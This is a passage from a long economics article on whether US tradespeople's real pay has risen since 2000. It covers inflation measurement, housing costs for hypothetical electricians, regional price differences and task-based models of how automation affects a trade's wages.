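| 2025 | $1,376 | $1,101 | $1,204 | 91% |

Real pay first fell between 2000 and 2005, during a housing boom. Electricians' median pay rose from $701 to only $713 while prices rose by 13%, so their real pay fell by a tenth. Real pay in the construction and maintenance group fell by 6%.

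Much of the apparent recovery in pay during the recession that followed was probably illusory. Prices fell slightly in 2009, and the layoffs described earlier likely removed many of the lowest-paid workers from the figures. From 2009 to 2014 the group's pay rose by 5% in dollars while prices rose by 10%, so real pay fell back to its 2005 level.

The group's real pay rose by nearly 10% from 2014 to 2020, its best years of the period, though layoffs pushed up the 2020 figure. Inflation then erased most of that gain. Between 2020 and 2023 the group's median pay rose by 11% and prices rose by 18%, so real pay fell despite large raises.

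By 2025 the group had regained about two-thirds of that loss. Electricians did better, but almost all of their recovery comes from the doubtful jump in 2025. From 2001 to 2024, their real median pay was never more than half a percent above its 2000 level.

Inflation picked up again in 2026. Prices in May were 4.2% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and energy accounted for much of the increase. By October petrol cost 37.4% more than a year earlier. The CPI-U reached 337.5 that month, which makes the electrician's $701 in 2000 equivalent to $1,374. An electrician still earning the 2025 median of $1,376 would therefore have lost the whole 5% gain and had almost exactly the same purchasing power as in 2000.

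The median weekly earnings of the group as a whole rose 5.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $1,176, while the median for all full-time workers rose 1.5% and prices rose 3.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers, Third Quarter 2026* (2026). After inflation, the group's median rose about 1.6% and the median for all full-time workers fell about 2%. A single quarter can mislead, however. Three months earlier, the median for all workers was up 4.6% on the year, ahead of inflation.

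Recent comparisons also have to allow for a missing month of price data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect October's prices during the federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. According to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, it carried forward September's prices for most goods and April's for rents, which amounted to assuming that rents had not changed. It published no overall index for October, so the 2025 average covers eleven months, and there is no official 12-month inflation rate for October 2026.

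Most goods prices caught up in November, but rents did not until April 2026. Bureau of Labor Statistics researchers tried several other ways of filling the gap and found that the two rent indexes were roughly 0.25% to 0.6% too low in the meantime. Rents make up about a third of the CPI-U, so the whole index was probably 0.1% to 0.2% too low from November 2025 to March 2026.

The low index values hardly affect a comparison of 2000 with 2025, because they account for only two of the eleven months in the 2025 average. They matter more for a claim about one year's real pay. Published inflation rates for November 2025 to March 2026 were slightly too low. Because the Bureau does not revise the CPI-U, rates for November 2026 to March 2027 will be slightly too high, since they start from the same low base. Where real pay has changed by only a few tenths of a percent over one of these periods, the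 error could determine whether it appears to have risen or fallen.

### Falling behind other workers

The choice of price index does not affect relative pay, because both groups' pay is adjusted by the same index. Median pay in the construction and maintenance group fell from 101% of the all-worker median in 2000 to 91% in 2025. Half of that fall had happened by 2005.

| Pay as a share of the all-worker median | 2000 | 2024 | 2025 |
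|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 122% | 105% | 114% |
| Carpenters | 92% | 80% | 85% |
| Machinists | 102% | 93% | – |

This is the best evidence in the pay data that the trades have been hollowed out, if that means they have lost standing. Tradespeople could buy about as much as before, or a little more, while the typical American worker moved ahead of them.

The mix of jobs in the comparison group has also changed. Managers and professionals made up 46% of full-time workers in the third quarter of 2026, with median pay of $1,671 a week. As more people move into such jobs, the overall median rises even if no existing job pays any better. This shift probably explains part of the trades' relative decline, and that part doesn't mean customers value a carpenter's work less.

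Whether the trades pay above or below average depends on which workers are counted and whether the comparison uses the median or the mean. In the employer survey, median pay for construction and extraction workers in May 2025 was $59,550, 17% above the median for all occupations. That survey includes part-time workers, many of them in low-paid service jobs, who lower the overall median. The same construction and extraction workers' mean pay was 6% below the mean for all occupations, which very high salaries pull up.

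Sources disagree even on whether construction pay has recently risen faster than pay overall. Pro Builder's *Despite Rising Wages, Construction Shortage Persists* (2025) cites figures from the lending website LendingTree showing that construction workers' median hourly pay rose by 21.1% from 2021 to 2024, compared with 8.2% for the whole country. The CPS shows the reverse, with rises of 13% for the construction and maintenance group and 16% for all full-time workers. The 8.2% figure is hard to accept for typical full-time workers. Prices rose by 16% in those years, so it would mean a real pay cut of nearly 7%, whereas the CPS median kept pace with prices.

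The evidence is more consistent for the period since then. Average hourly pay in construction was 18.4% above the private-sector average in May 2024 and 20.6% above it in June 2026, according to AGC's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment, 2024-2026* (2026), a contractors' association's table of federal data. ADP Research's analysis of payroll records shows that pay for electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling workers began to grow faster than the national rate in 2023. Carpenters' pay growth had lagged behind the national rate since the records began in 2020. In the CPS, the construction and maintenance group's relative pay rose from 92% in the third quarter of 2025 to 95% a year later, although some of the rise was due to a weak quarter for other workers.

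Wages in the skilled trades have also grown more slowly than those of less skilled construction workers. Chammout and El-Adaway (2025), in *Understanding the Underlying Trends in US Construction Labor Wages*, grouped construction occupations by how their wages and employment changed from 1999 to 2023. They found the largest wage increases among low-paid workers such as trades' helpers. MPA's *Rising wages for unskilled construction workers reshape US housing market* puts the increases at 2.75% to 3.5% a year for lower-paid workers and less than 2.5% for most skilled trades.

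The CPI-U rose by about 2.5% a year over the same period, and the PCE index by 2.2%. Adjusted for the CPI-U, pay in most skilled trades in the study lost a little purchasing power, while the lower-paid workers' pay gained 0.2% to 0.9% a year.

Some of the helpers' gain may have come from the worst-paid jobs disappearing first, which would raise the average. Chammout wrote in a trade-press article that the number of unskilled helpers had halved since 1999. A shortage of recruits could also explain the gain, since 88% of construction firms reported trouble finding workers and unskilled jobs were the hardest to fill. When people stop applying, one would expect employment to fall and wages to rise. If machines had simply made helpers unnecessary, their wages should have weakened.

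The study also tested whether wage changes in one occupation helped predict later changes in another. Wages for labourers and carpenters tended to change first, followed by those for electricians, plumbers and supervisors. Chammout explains this as the influence of trades that work early in a project on those that come later. But the test establishes only the order of the changes, and a building boom that reached the early trades first would produce the same pattern.

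Relative to the all-worker median, pay fell by similar amounts across the skilled trades between 2000–02 and 2022–24, the last three years for which all the series exist. The fall was about 10% for machinists, 11% for carpenters and 12% for electricians, and the samples are too small for these differences to mean much. If automation had been the main force holding down trades pay, machinists should have fallen well behind the others, but there is no sign of this in the pay of those who kept their jobs.

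## Accounting for housing costs

Shelter makes up more than a third of the CPI-U, so real-pay figures adjusted with that index already account for housing costs. However, they reflect only an average across renters and homeowners.

### How the CPI counts rent and ownership

In September 2026, tenants' rent had a weight of 7.7% in the CPI-U and owners' equivalent rent had 25.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Owners' equivalent rent is what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. To set its weight, the Bureau asks owners what they think their home would rent for, unfurnished and without utilities. The weight is large because owners outnumber tenants and their homes would, on average, rent for more, according to the Bureau's *CPI rent and owners' equivalent rent (OER) questions and answers*. Wage-earning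 households rent more often, so in the CPI-W rent has recently had a weight of about 10.5% and owners' equivalent rent about 21.7%, according to the Bureau.

Owners' guesses at what their homes would rent for affect only the weight of owner-occupied housing in the index. *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains how the Bureau calculates the change in price from the rents tenants pay. Data collectors visit a handful of rented homes in each sampled neighbourhood and return to each home every six months. The Bureau divides the average rent by the average six months earlier and takes the sixth root, so a 3% rise over six months enters the index as about 0.5% a month. To measure owners' housing costs, it uses the same rents with utilities removed, and since 2023 it has given extra weight to detached houses, which are only about a quarter of the sample.

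Some tenants don't respond to the rent survey, which could bias the result if their rents rise faster or slower than other tenants' rents. Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026), in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*, tried several ways of estimating the missing rents and got similar indexes from all of them, so any bias is probably modest.

The lag is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a home. Most tenants in the sample are staying put, often in the middle of a lease. Suppose landlords add 12% to every lease that starts or renews from January onwards and make no further increases. A tenant who signs a lease in January pays the full 12% at once, but if a twelfth of leases come up each month, the average rent paid rises by about 1% a month for a year. Because the Bureau averages over six months, its index rises by only 0.2% in January and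 doesn't reach 1% a month until June.

Rents on new leases surged in 2021 and 2022, but shelter inflation in the CPI did not peak until March 2023, at 8.2%, and was still 3.6% in September 2025, according to US Inflation Calculator. This lag makes the CPI a poor guide to a new tenant's real pay over one or two years. Over 25 years the lag hardly matters, because rents on old leases eventually catch up with those on new ones.

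### Why house prices and mortgage interest are left out

Until the early 1950s the CPI assumed that owners' costs moved with rents. Rent controls made that assumption unpopular, and the Bureau switched to counting the costs of buying and keeping a house. Just before the Bureau abandoned that method in 1983, house purchase made up 9.9% of the index, mortgage interest 9.8%, and property tax, insurance and repairs another 5.8% (Poole, Ptacek and Verbrugge, 2005, *Treatment of owner-occupied housing in the CPI*).

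The Bureau justified the change by arguing that a house is an asset. People consume the shelter it provides over decades, and the owner becomes richer if its price rises. Counting mortgage payments also produces odd results. Poole and colleagues pointed out that an owner who sells a bond to pay off the mortgage would seem to have almost no housing costs the next month, even though nothing about the house has changed.

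Many economists prefer a third measure in principle, the *user cost*, which treats owning as buying a house, living in it for a year and selling it:

user cost = house price × (interest rate + upkeep, tax and depreciation − expected price growth)

For a $400,000 house with interest at 6.5%, upkeep and other costs at 2.5%, and expected price growth of 4%, the user cost is 5% of the price, or $20,000 a year. If the owner comes to expect growth of only 2%, the user cost rises to $28,000, even though the owner's bills haven't changed. If the owner expects growth of 10%, the user cost is negative. A price index that rises by 40% when people become more pessimistic about house prices would be hard to use for wage contracts.

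Jonathan Hazell, an economist who helped reconstruct the method used before 1983, told Full Stack Economics that it produced more volatile inflation figures, but not higher or lower ones on average (*Why the government took home prices out of its main inflation index*). This contradicts the claim, sometimes made, that the 1983 change has hidden inflation ever since. House prices have risen a great deal since 1983, but mortgage rates have also fallen sharply.

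Owners' equivalent rent still reflects some owners' housing costs poorly. Marketplace (2024) gave the example of a homeowner who locked in a low mortgage rate years ago and almost certainly pays less each month than the house would rent for. When local rents rise, the CPI records a higher cost of living for that owner, even though the mortgage payment has not changed.

### Britain's two indexes

Britain's main index, also called the CPI, includes tenants' rents but leaves out the cost of owning a home. A second index, the CPIH, adds owner-occupiers' housing costs, which the Office for National Statistics estimates from the rents of similar homes, much as the American CPI does. In the weights that took effect in February 2026, those costs make up 18.1% of the CPIH. Housing, water and household fuel together make up 31.4% of the CPIH and 13.1% of the CPI, according to the Office for National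 Statistics.

The choice between the CPI and the CPIH matters when rents rise at a different pace from other prices. If owners' estimated costs rise by 7% and everything else by 3%, the CPI rises by 3% and the CPIH by 3.7%. A plumber's 3.5% raise would then be a real increase under the CPI but a real cut under the CPIH. In the year to October 2026 the choice made almost no difference, as inflation was 3.6% on the CPI and 3.7% on the CPIH (EconoTimes, *UK CPIH Inflation Rises to 3.7% as ONS Updates Import-Intensity Data*, 2026).

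Neither index includes mortgage interest. The British statisticians argue that interest is the price of borrowing money rather than of shelter, and that households as a group also receive interest on their savings. They count mortgage interest in separate figures, the Household Costs Indices, which are closer to what a borrower pays. All of these indexes follow rents across existing and new tenancies, so British figures have a similar lag.

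### An electrician's rent, deposit and mortgage

Comparing housing costs directly with pay shows the pressure of housing more simply. The table does this using the electricians' median pay before tax, from FRED.

| | 2000 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median weekly pay | $701 | $1,060 | $1,376 |
| Median monthly rent, with utilities | $602 | $1,191 | about $1,545 |
| Median price of a new house | about $168,000 | $383,000 | $415,400 |
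| Average 30-year mortgage rate | 8.05% | 2.96% | 6.6% |
| **Weeks of pay for a year's rent** | 10.3 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| **Weeks of pay for a 20% deposit** | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| Monthly mortgage payment | $991 | $1,285 | $2,122 |
| **Mortgage payment as a share of pay** | 33% | 28% | 36% |

The rents are Census Bureau medians. The 2025 rent is an estimate, the 2024 median of $1,487 raised by 3.9%, which was average shelter inflation in the first nine months of 2025. The house prices average the quarterly medians for newly built homes, with the 2021 figure from FRED's *Median Sales Price of Houses Sold for the United States* and the 2025 figure from a later revision by FRED. The mortgage rates are annual averages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders, and the 2021 rate was the lowest on record, according to AmeriSave. The payment comes from the standard formula for a fixed-rate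 loan, with the yearly rate divided by 12 to give a monthly one:

monthly payment = loan × monthly rate ÷ (1 − (1 + monthly rate)^−360)

A year's rent took three more weeks of an electrician's pay in 2025 than in 2000. The whole increase had happened by 2021, but this finding depends on the large and doubtful jump in electricians' pay in 2025. At the 2024 median of $1,214 a week, the 2025 rent would take 15.3 weeks of pay.

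The best year to buy depends on whether a buyer finds the deposit or the monthly payment harder to afford. Relative to pay, the deposit was at its highest in 2021, at 72 weeks of pay, while the monthly payment was at its lowest. An electrician saving a tenth of gross pay would have needed about nine years to save the deposit at 2000 prices and pay, and nearly 14 years at 2021 prices and pay. However, the monthly payment took 28% of pay in 2021, less than in 2000, when houses were far cheaper but interest rates were far higher.

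By 2025 both costs were higher than in 2000. If the mortgage rate had still been 8.05%, the payment would have taken 41% of pay instead of 36%, so the lower rate offset a good part of the rise in prices. The 36% is based on the 2025 pay figure, and would be 40% using the 2024 median.

House prices and monthly mortgage payments can move in opposite directions, as they did in 2026. According to FRED's *Median Sales Price of New Houses Sold for the United States*, the median new house cost $393,300 in the third quarter of 2026, 5% less than the 2025 average. But the mortgage rate had reached 7.32% by late October, according to Rocket Mortgage's *Mortgage rate history* (2026). At that rate, the monthly payment on the median new house is about $2,161, slightly more than it was in 2025.

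New-house prices also understate the long-run rise for many first-time buyers, who usually buy older homes. The median existing home cost roughly $145,000 in 2000 and, according to the National Association of Home Builders, $405,400 in December 2025. A 20% deposit on the median existing home rose from about 41 weeks of an electrician's pay to 59.

Many buyers put down much less than 20%. Government-insured loans allow deposits as low as 3.5%, which would have been about 11 weeks of pay in 2025. Payments on the larger loan would then take 43% of pay, before the cost of the insurance. Because a smaller deposit means larger payments, both figures are needed to measure the cost of buying.

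### Building an index with a chosen housing share

To turn these costs into a real-pay figure, one can build a price index for a particular kind of household:

price ratio = (housing share × housing cost ratio) + ((1 − housing share) × ratio for other prices)

The housing share is the fraction of spending that went on housing in the starting year. Between 2000 and 2025, the median rent rose by a factor of 2.57, and prices for everything except shelter rose by a factor of roughly 1.73. Suppose an electrician in 2000 took home 80% of gross pay, spent all of it and rented at the median. The housing share is then 0.25, and the price ratio is (0.25 × 2.57) + (0.75 × 1.73), or 1.94. Pay rose by a factor of 1.963, so real pay rose by about 1%, compared with 5% when adjusted by the CPI-U.

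The result is sensitive to the share of spending that goes to rent. For a tenant who spent 40% on rent in 2000, the price ratio is 2.07 and real pay fell by about 5%. The share must be the one from the starting year, because rent had grown to 32% of the first tenant's spending by 2025, and using that share instead would turn the 1% gain into a 2% loss.

The real gain also depends on the choice of rent series. The median rent rises when the same home costs more, but also when the typical rented home gets bigger or better. The Bureau's rent index tracks the same homes over time and rose less, by roughly 135% to 140%. With that index, the first tenant's real gain is about 4%.

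Adjusting pay with the CPI and then subtracting housing costs is a common mistake that counts the rise in rents twice, because the CPI already includes it. The tenant took home $561 a week in 2000 and had $422 left after rent. In 2025 the tenant took home $1,101 a week and had $744 left.

| Method | Change in what is left after rent |
|---|---|
| Subtract rent, then adjust with prices other than shelter | +2% |
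| Adjust pay and rent with the full CPI-U, then subtract rent | −6% |

Both methods start from the same pay and rent. The second shows a loss only because it counts the rent increase twice, first by subtracting the higher rent from pay and then by reducing the value of the remaining money to account for it. Claims that pay has collapsed "after inflation and housing" are worth checking for this error.

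### Four electricians on the same wage

Four hypothetical electricians each earn $1,376 a week in 2025. The first rents, the second bought a house in 2000 and has never refinanced, the third bought in 2021, and the fourth has just finished an apprenticeship and is buying now.

Each is compared with someone who earned $701 in 2000. The tenant's counterpart paid the median rent. The others' counterpart had just bought a median-priced new house and was paying $991 a month, about 41% of take-home pay. The last column shows the result if the true median in 2025 was still $1,214.

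| | Monthly cost in 2025 | Share of gross pay | Real pay since 2000 | On pay of $1,214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | $1,545 | 26% | +1% | −11% |
| Bought in 2000 | $991 | 17% | +37% | +21% |
| Bought in 2021 | $1,285 | 22% | +26% | +12% |
| Buying now | $2,122 | 36% | +3% | −9% |

These rough numbers exclude property tax, insurance and repairs, and they include the whole mortgage payment as a cost even though part of it repays the loan and builds the owner's wealth. They also exclude the deposit, which took the newest buyer 12 more weeks of pay than it took the buyer in 2000, and the large rise in the value of the older owners' houses.

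Still, the gap between the first two rows is far larger than any produced by the choice of official price index. All four workers have the same trade and wage, so automation can't explain why one is barely better off than in 2000 and another is better off by a third. The difference comes from when they bought their homes. An older electrician who thinks the trade has paid well and a younger one who thinks it has gone nowhere could both be right about their own finances.

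An apprentice earning 60% of the qualified wage would spend 59% of gross pay on the same mortgage, more than most lenders would accept.

### Should borrowing costs count?

The CPI can't directly show the new buyer's problem because it doesn't include mortgage rates. In *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living*, Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues (2024) argued that this omission explains why Americans were so unhappy about the economy in 2023, when unemployment was low and official inflation was falling. They built an index similar to the pre-1983 CPI and added interest on car loans and other personal borrowing. By that measure, inflation peaked at 18% in 2022, about twice the official rate, as Mason noted in *At Barron's*.

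The new measure accounted for almost three-quarters of the gap in 2023 between how consumers felt and how they would usually feel given unemployment, inflation and share prices. Countries where interest rates rose most also tended to have the gloomiest consumers relative to the state of their economies.

Some critics replied that people were actually upset about petrol and grocery prices. Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer (2024), in *The True Cost of Living*, answered that the gap hardly changed when they allowed for those prices. They also said that the Bureau had good reasons for removing interest from the CPI and should not put it back. Their claim is about what consumers notice, which is narrower than a claim that the CPI is wrong.

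A weakness of the 18% figure is that most owners in 2022 had fixed-rate loans and were not paying the new rate. Chodorow-Reich, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Homeownership and the Cost of Living*, tried to build an index that accounts for this. They surveyed people on how much wealth they would give up to own instead of rent, and used the answers in a model in which households age, move, save for deposits and take out 30-year loans. They then permanently raised the model's mortgage rate by two percentage points and held rents fixed.

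| Measure | Effect of the higher mortgage rate |
|---|---|
| Owners' equivalent rent | None |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' shelter index | +2.6% |
| One-year user cost | +40% |

The user cost jumps when interest rates rise because it applies the new rate to every owner and adds an expected fall in house prices. In the model, only people taking out new loans pay more at first, so the higher cost spreads slowly through the population. This fits the four electricians well, since higher rates greatly increased the monthly payment of the one buying now without changing the payment of the one who bought in 2000. An average across owners doesn't show this difference.

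In the same model, however, unexpected inflation in 2021 and 2022 made borrowers better off by reducing the real value of their existing mortgages. An electrician with a fixed mortgage payment gains when pay rises in line with prices, even if the raise buys no more in the shops.

Including mortgage costs in a cost-of-living index would raise measured inflation whenever the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. Chodorow-Reich and Mehrotra (2026) accept this but argue that the Fed need not react to that part of the rise. An index that suits a central bank may therefore leave out costs that matter when judging whether a wage covers the bills.

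Including mortgage interest in housing costs makes less difference to real pay since 2000 than one might expect from the argument about 2022, because mortgage rates were lower in 2025 than in 2000. Between those years, the price of a new house rose by about 147% and the payment on a new mortgage by 114%, while electricians' pay rose by 96%.

A measure based on the payment alone still leaves out the years of saving beforehand. *The cost of homeownership* (Duarte, Rodrigues and Teles Morais, 2025), an early draft, models a household that rents while saving for a deposit, buys, and then pays off the loan. It compares that household's lifetime spending on other things with that of an imaginary household that lives rent-free. By this measure, the cost of becoming an owner rose between 2000 and 2023 by 30% for the median first-time buyer and by 60% for buyers on the lowest incomes, but didn't rise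 for the top fifth of earners.

Their explanation depends on deposits. If lenders demand 30% down instead of 20% on the $415,400 house, the monthly payment falls from $2,122 to $1,857, so an affordability index based on payments improves. But the deposit rises from 60 weeks of an electrician's pay to 91. Duarte and colleagues attribute part of the increase to tighter lending rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which had this kind of effect. The estimate depends on a model of how people save and leaves out gains in house prices, so it is better evidence of who faces the higher barrier than of exactly how high it is.

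### Where the work is

National averages also hide differences between places. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes *regional price parities*, which measure price levels in each state and metropolitan area, with the national average set to 100. Dividing local pay by the parity and multiplying by 100 adjusts it to national average prices. An electrician who earns $80,000 in a city with a parity of 115 has about the same purchasing power as one who earns $62,000 where the parity is 90 (about $69,600 and $68,900 after adjustment). Most goods cost similar amounts across the country, so rent accounts for much of the difference in price levels.

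Pay in some states remains high after adjustment for living costs. Construction Coverage, a trade publication, used the parities to adjust the average pay of construction and extraction workers in 2024. The national mean was $63,920. Adjusted pay exceeded $69,000 in California, Oregon and Washington, and was highest in Illinois, at $80,734. Many of the best-paying states have strong unions or laws that set minimum pay on public projects. State averages can hide higher costs in expensive cities, though, and a parity measures only a place's cost of living in a given year, not whether its workers have gained since 2000.

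Parities may also overstate the cost of living in expensive cities. Statisticians usually use the rents of homes with similar features to estimate what an owner-occupied home would rent for. Diamond and Diamond found that such methods overestimate these rents in the most expensive areas and underestimate them in the cheapest. Under the usual approach, owner-occupied housing appears 225% more expensive in San Francisco than in Detroit, while their own method gives a smaller gap.

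Several studies have asked whether workers without degrees still gain by moving to high-wage places after paying for housing. Ganong and Shoag (2017), in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, compared lawyers and janitors in the New York area with those in the Deep South. In 1960, both groups had much more left after housing costs in New York than in the South. By 2010, lawyers still had more left in New York, but janitors had slightly less. Ganong and Shoag argue that strict building rules in rich states turned demand for homes into higher prices instead of more homes, and lower-paid workers stopped moving there.

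*Moving to Density* (Hoxie, Shoag and Veuger, 2023) found a similar reversal in half a century of census data. Workers without degrees once had more money left after housing costs in denser places than in less dense ones, but they now have less.

Diamond and Moretti (2021), in *Where Is Standard of Living the Highest?*, used bank and card records to measure what people bought. College graduates consumed about as much in expensive cities as in cheap ones. High-school graduates consumed less in expensive cities, and people who had not finished high school consumed 27% less in the most expensive area than in the cheapest.

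These findings are relevant to most tradespeople, who have no degree, but a janitor's pay is a poor guide to a licensed electrician's. City electricians often have union pay scales and a licence that limits competition, and the adjusted figures for Illinois and the West Coast suggest that construction workers there keep some of their extra pay. The research is probably a better guide for apprentices and helpers, who pay the same city rents on much lower wages. Electricians who bought homes before prices rose can combine a big-city wage with an old mortgage, while younger colleagues on the same site may have to live an hour or more away to afford a house.

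## How automation can raise or lower a trade's pay

Automation could have lowered electricians' wages by taking over work they used to charge for, or raised them by making an hour of their remaining work more valuable. Economists who study this usually start from tasks instead of whole jobs. An electrician's job includes reading plans, pulling cable, bending conduit, finding faults and writing invoices, and a machine rarely takes over all of these tasks.

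### Losing tasks and gaining new ones

In the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) set out in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, employers give each task to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply. Automation means that a machine becomes the cheapest way to do something people did before. The *displacement effect* lowers pay, because the same workers now compete for fewer tasks. The *productivity effect* raises it, because cheaper production increases total output and with it the demand for tasks that still need people. In the simplest version of the model, the two combine as follows:

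change in a group's real pay = growth in output per worker − share of the group's tasks lost to machines

A group's pay falls while output per worker rises whenever the share of tasks the group loses is larger than the growth in output. For example, a group of workers might earn 5% of national income and lose 10% of its tasks to machines that are about 30% cheaper. If owners of capital receive 40% of national income, the model's formulas give a rise of about 1.1% in output per worker across the economy. The displaced group's pay falls by about 9%, and everyone else's rises by 1.1%. The risk of a fall is greatest when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, because the economy then gains little to offset the lost tasks.

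A better tool for a task that people still do has no displacement effect. A nail gun, for example, doesn't take any tasks away from a carpenter. In the model, the tool raises the carpenter's relative pay if buyers buy much more carpentry when it gets cheaper, and lowers it if they don't.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on 500 groups of American workers, defined by age, sex, education, race and country of birth. They estimated how much work each group lost to automation, based on the routine work it did in industries that adopted robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. Those losses accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in relative pay between the groups from 1980 to 2016. This automation raised the economy's overall productivity by only 3.4% over those 36 years, which is consistent with machines that displace many workers but save little money.

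This is probably the strongest general evidence for the automation claim, but it isn't specifically about trades. None of the 500 groups is a trade, and 20 of the 36 years studied came before 2000. The main estimates also compare groups with one another, so they can't show whether anyone's real pay fell. To estimate that, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a fuller version of the model, which put the loss for men who had not finished high school at 8.8%.

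The fuller version includes "ripple effects", in which displaced workers look for other work and bid down pay there. A welder who loses a factory job and starts hanging doors adds to the supply of carpenters, so automation in a factory can lower pay on a building site that has no new machines. This weakens the comparison between machinists and carpenters. Their relative pay has fallen by similar amounts since 2000, which might mean that automation had little effect on machinists' pay, or that part of the effect spread to carpenters.

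New tasks counteract the displacement of workers by automation. When solar panels became common, for example, people were needed to install them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, called this the reinstatement effect. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

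Counting new work is difficult. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Americans in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But it gives two figures for the share of work in 2000 that was new in the 1990s, 11.4% and 4.4%, which come from different lists of titles. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new work pays more than additional jobs of a familiar kind because it requires skills that few people have yet. This advantage probably shrinks as more people learn the skills.

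### When cheaper work means more work

For a single trade, the gain to the whole economy from automation is usually too small to make up for the tasks the trade loses. The trade's own customers matter more, because they may buy more of its work when the price falls.

Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine takes over four of them. Labour is half the price of the job, so cutting labour by 40% cuts the price by 20%, if we ignore the cost of the machine. How many more jobs customers then buy depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. The effect on the trade's total hours is:

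hours after ÷ hours before = 0.6 × 0.8^(−elasticity)

| Price elasticity | Change in jobs sold | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −33% |
| 1 | +25% | −25% |
| 2.3 | +67% | 0% |
| 3 | +95% | +17% |

To keep everyone busy, the trade has to sell two-thirds more jobs at a price only a fifth lower. The break-even elasticity would be only 1.3 if labour made up 80% of the price, because the same saving in hours would then cut the price by 32%. It would be nearly 5 if the machine cost half as much as it saved, because the price would then fall by 10%. If the firm kept the whole saving as profit, customers would have no reason to buy more and total hours would fall by 40%.

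The elasticity of demand probably varies a great deal within a trade. A household with a burst pipe will pay almost any price for a repair, and a lower price won't lead it to buy more repairs. But a household considering a second bathroom may well go ahead if the quote falls by a fifth.

Automation's effect on employment also changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Jobs in these industries grew for decades, even as machines rapidly reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth or ton of steel, because lower prices led people to buy far more. Later, most people had as much as they wanted, and further automation cut employment. Knowing that a machine saves labour is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to a trade's hours.

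### From hours to pay

A fall in the hours that customers want does not necessarily lower pay by the same percentage, or even by much. The effect depends on how readily people enter and leave the trade. The next table continues the example with a slow case, in which a 1% change in pay changes the hours that workers offer by 1%, and a fast case, in which it changes them by 4%. The figures account for higher pay making each job more expensive for customers.

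| | Pay, slow supply | Hours, slow supply | Pay, fast supply | Hours, fast supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity 0.5 | −29% | −29% | −9% | −32% |
| Price elasticity 3 | +8% | +8% | +3% | +13% |

Pay in a trade rises or falls with demand for its workers, by an amount that depends on how supply responds. The supply of skilled tradespeople adjusts slowly at first, because apprenticeships take years and a 50-year-old toolmaker can't easily sell the same skill elsewhere. Over 25 years it adjusts much more, as young people choose other trades and older workers retire. Automation should therefore affect pay soon after the machines arrive, and increasingly affect the number of workers later. A comparison of pay in 2000 and 2025 could miss a severe loss for people working in, say, 2005.

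When a trade is easy to enter, new workers can cancel a pay gain entirely. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, gives the extreme example of American estate agents. When house prices rose, so did the commission on each sale, but so many new agents entered the business that average pay did not increase. Apprenticeships and licences make this less likely for plumbers.

The MIT economist David Autor has argued that machines generally increase the value of the tasks they cannot do. Cranes, excavators and nail guns have made builders highly productive, but he wrote that "a construction site without construction workers produces nothing" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, 2015).

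The blog post's objection is that this describes what the average worker produces, while pay depends on what one more worker would add. On a site with one excavator, the driver might move as much earth as fifty people with shovels, but a second driver would add almost no output. If plenty of people can drive an excavator, the contractor need not pay the first driver much more than a labourer. Autor allows for this, writing that a worker who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally see pay fall, and that a flood of qualified people will hold down any gain for those who can. High output per worker raises pay only when few people can do the remaining work.

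### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In more recent work, Autor and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, examine the role of scarcity. Their 2024 paper, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, opens by comparing school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both keep traffic from colliding, but the guards' median earnings were $36,370 a year and the controllers' were $137,380. Crossing guards earn less because almost anyone could start the job immediately.

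In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining tasks are harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, people with less training can enter and pay falls, even though the number of jobs may grow.

Between 1980 and 2018, computers raised the pay of accounting clerks in the United States and lowered that of stock clerks. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to solve problems. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. For stock clerks, software took over checking and pricing and left the counting and carrying. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their real hourly pay fell from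 $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured how expert a task is by scoring the words in official job descriptions, on the theory that writers use a rare, specialised word such as "conduit" only when plain words won't do. They then matched task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 by meaning to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. Electricians scored 0.91 standard deviations above the average occupation, while carpenters scored almost exactly at the average. Electricians earned about 26% more.

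| Change in an occupation's tasks | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

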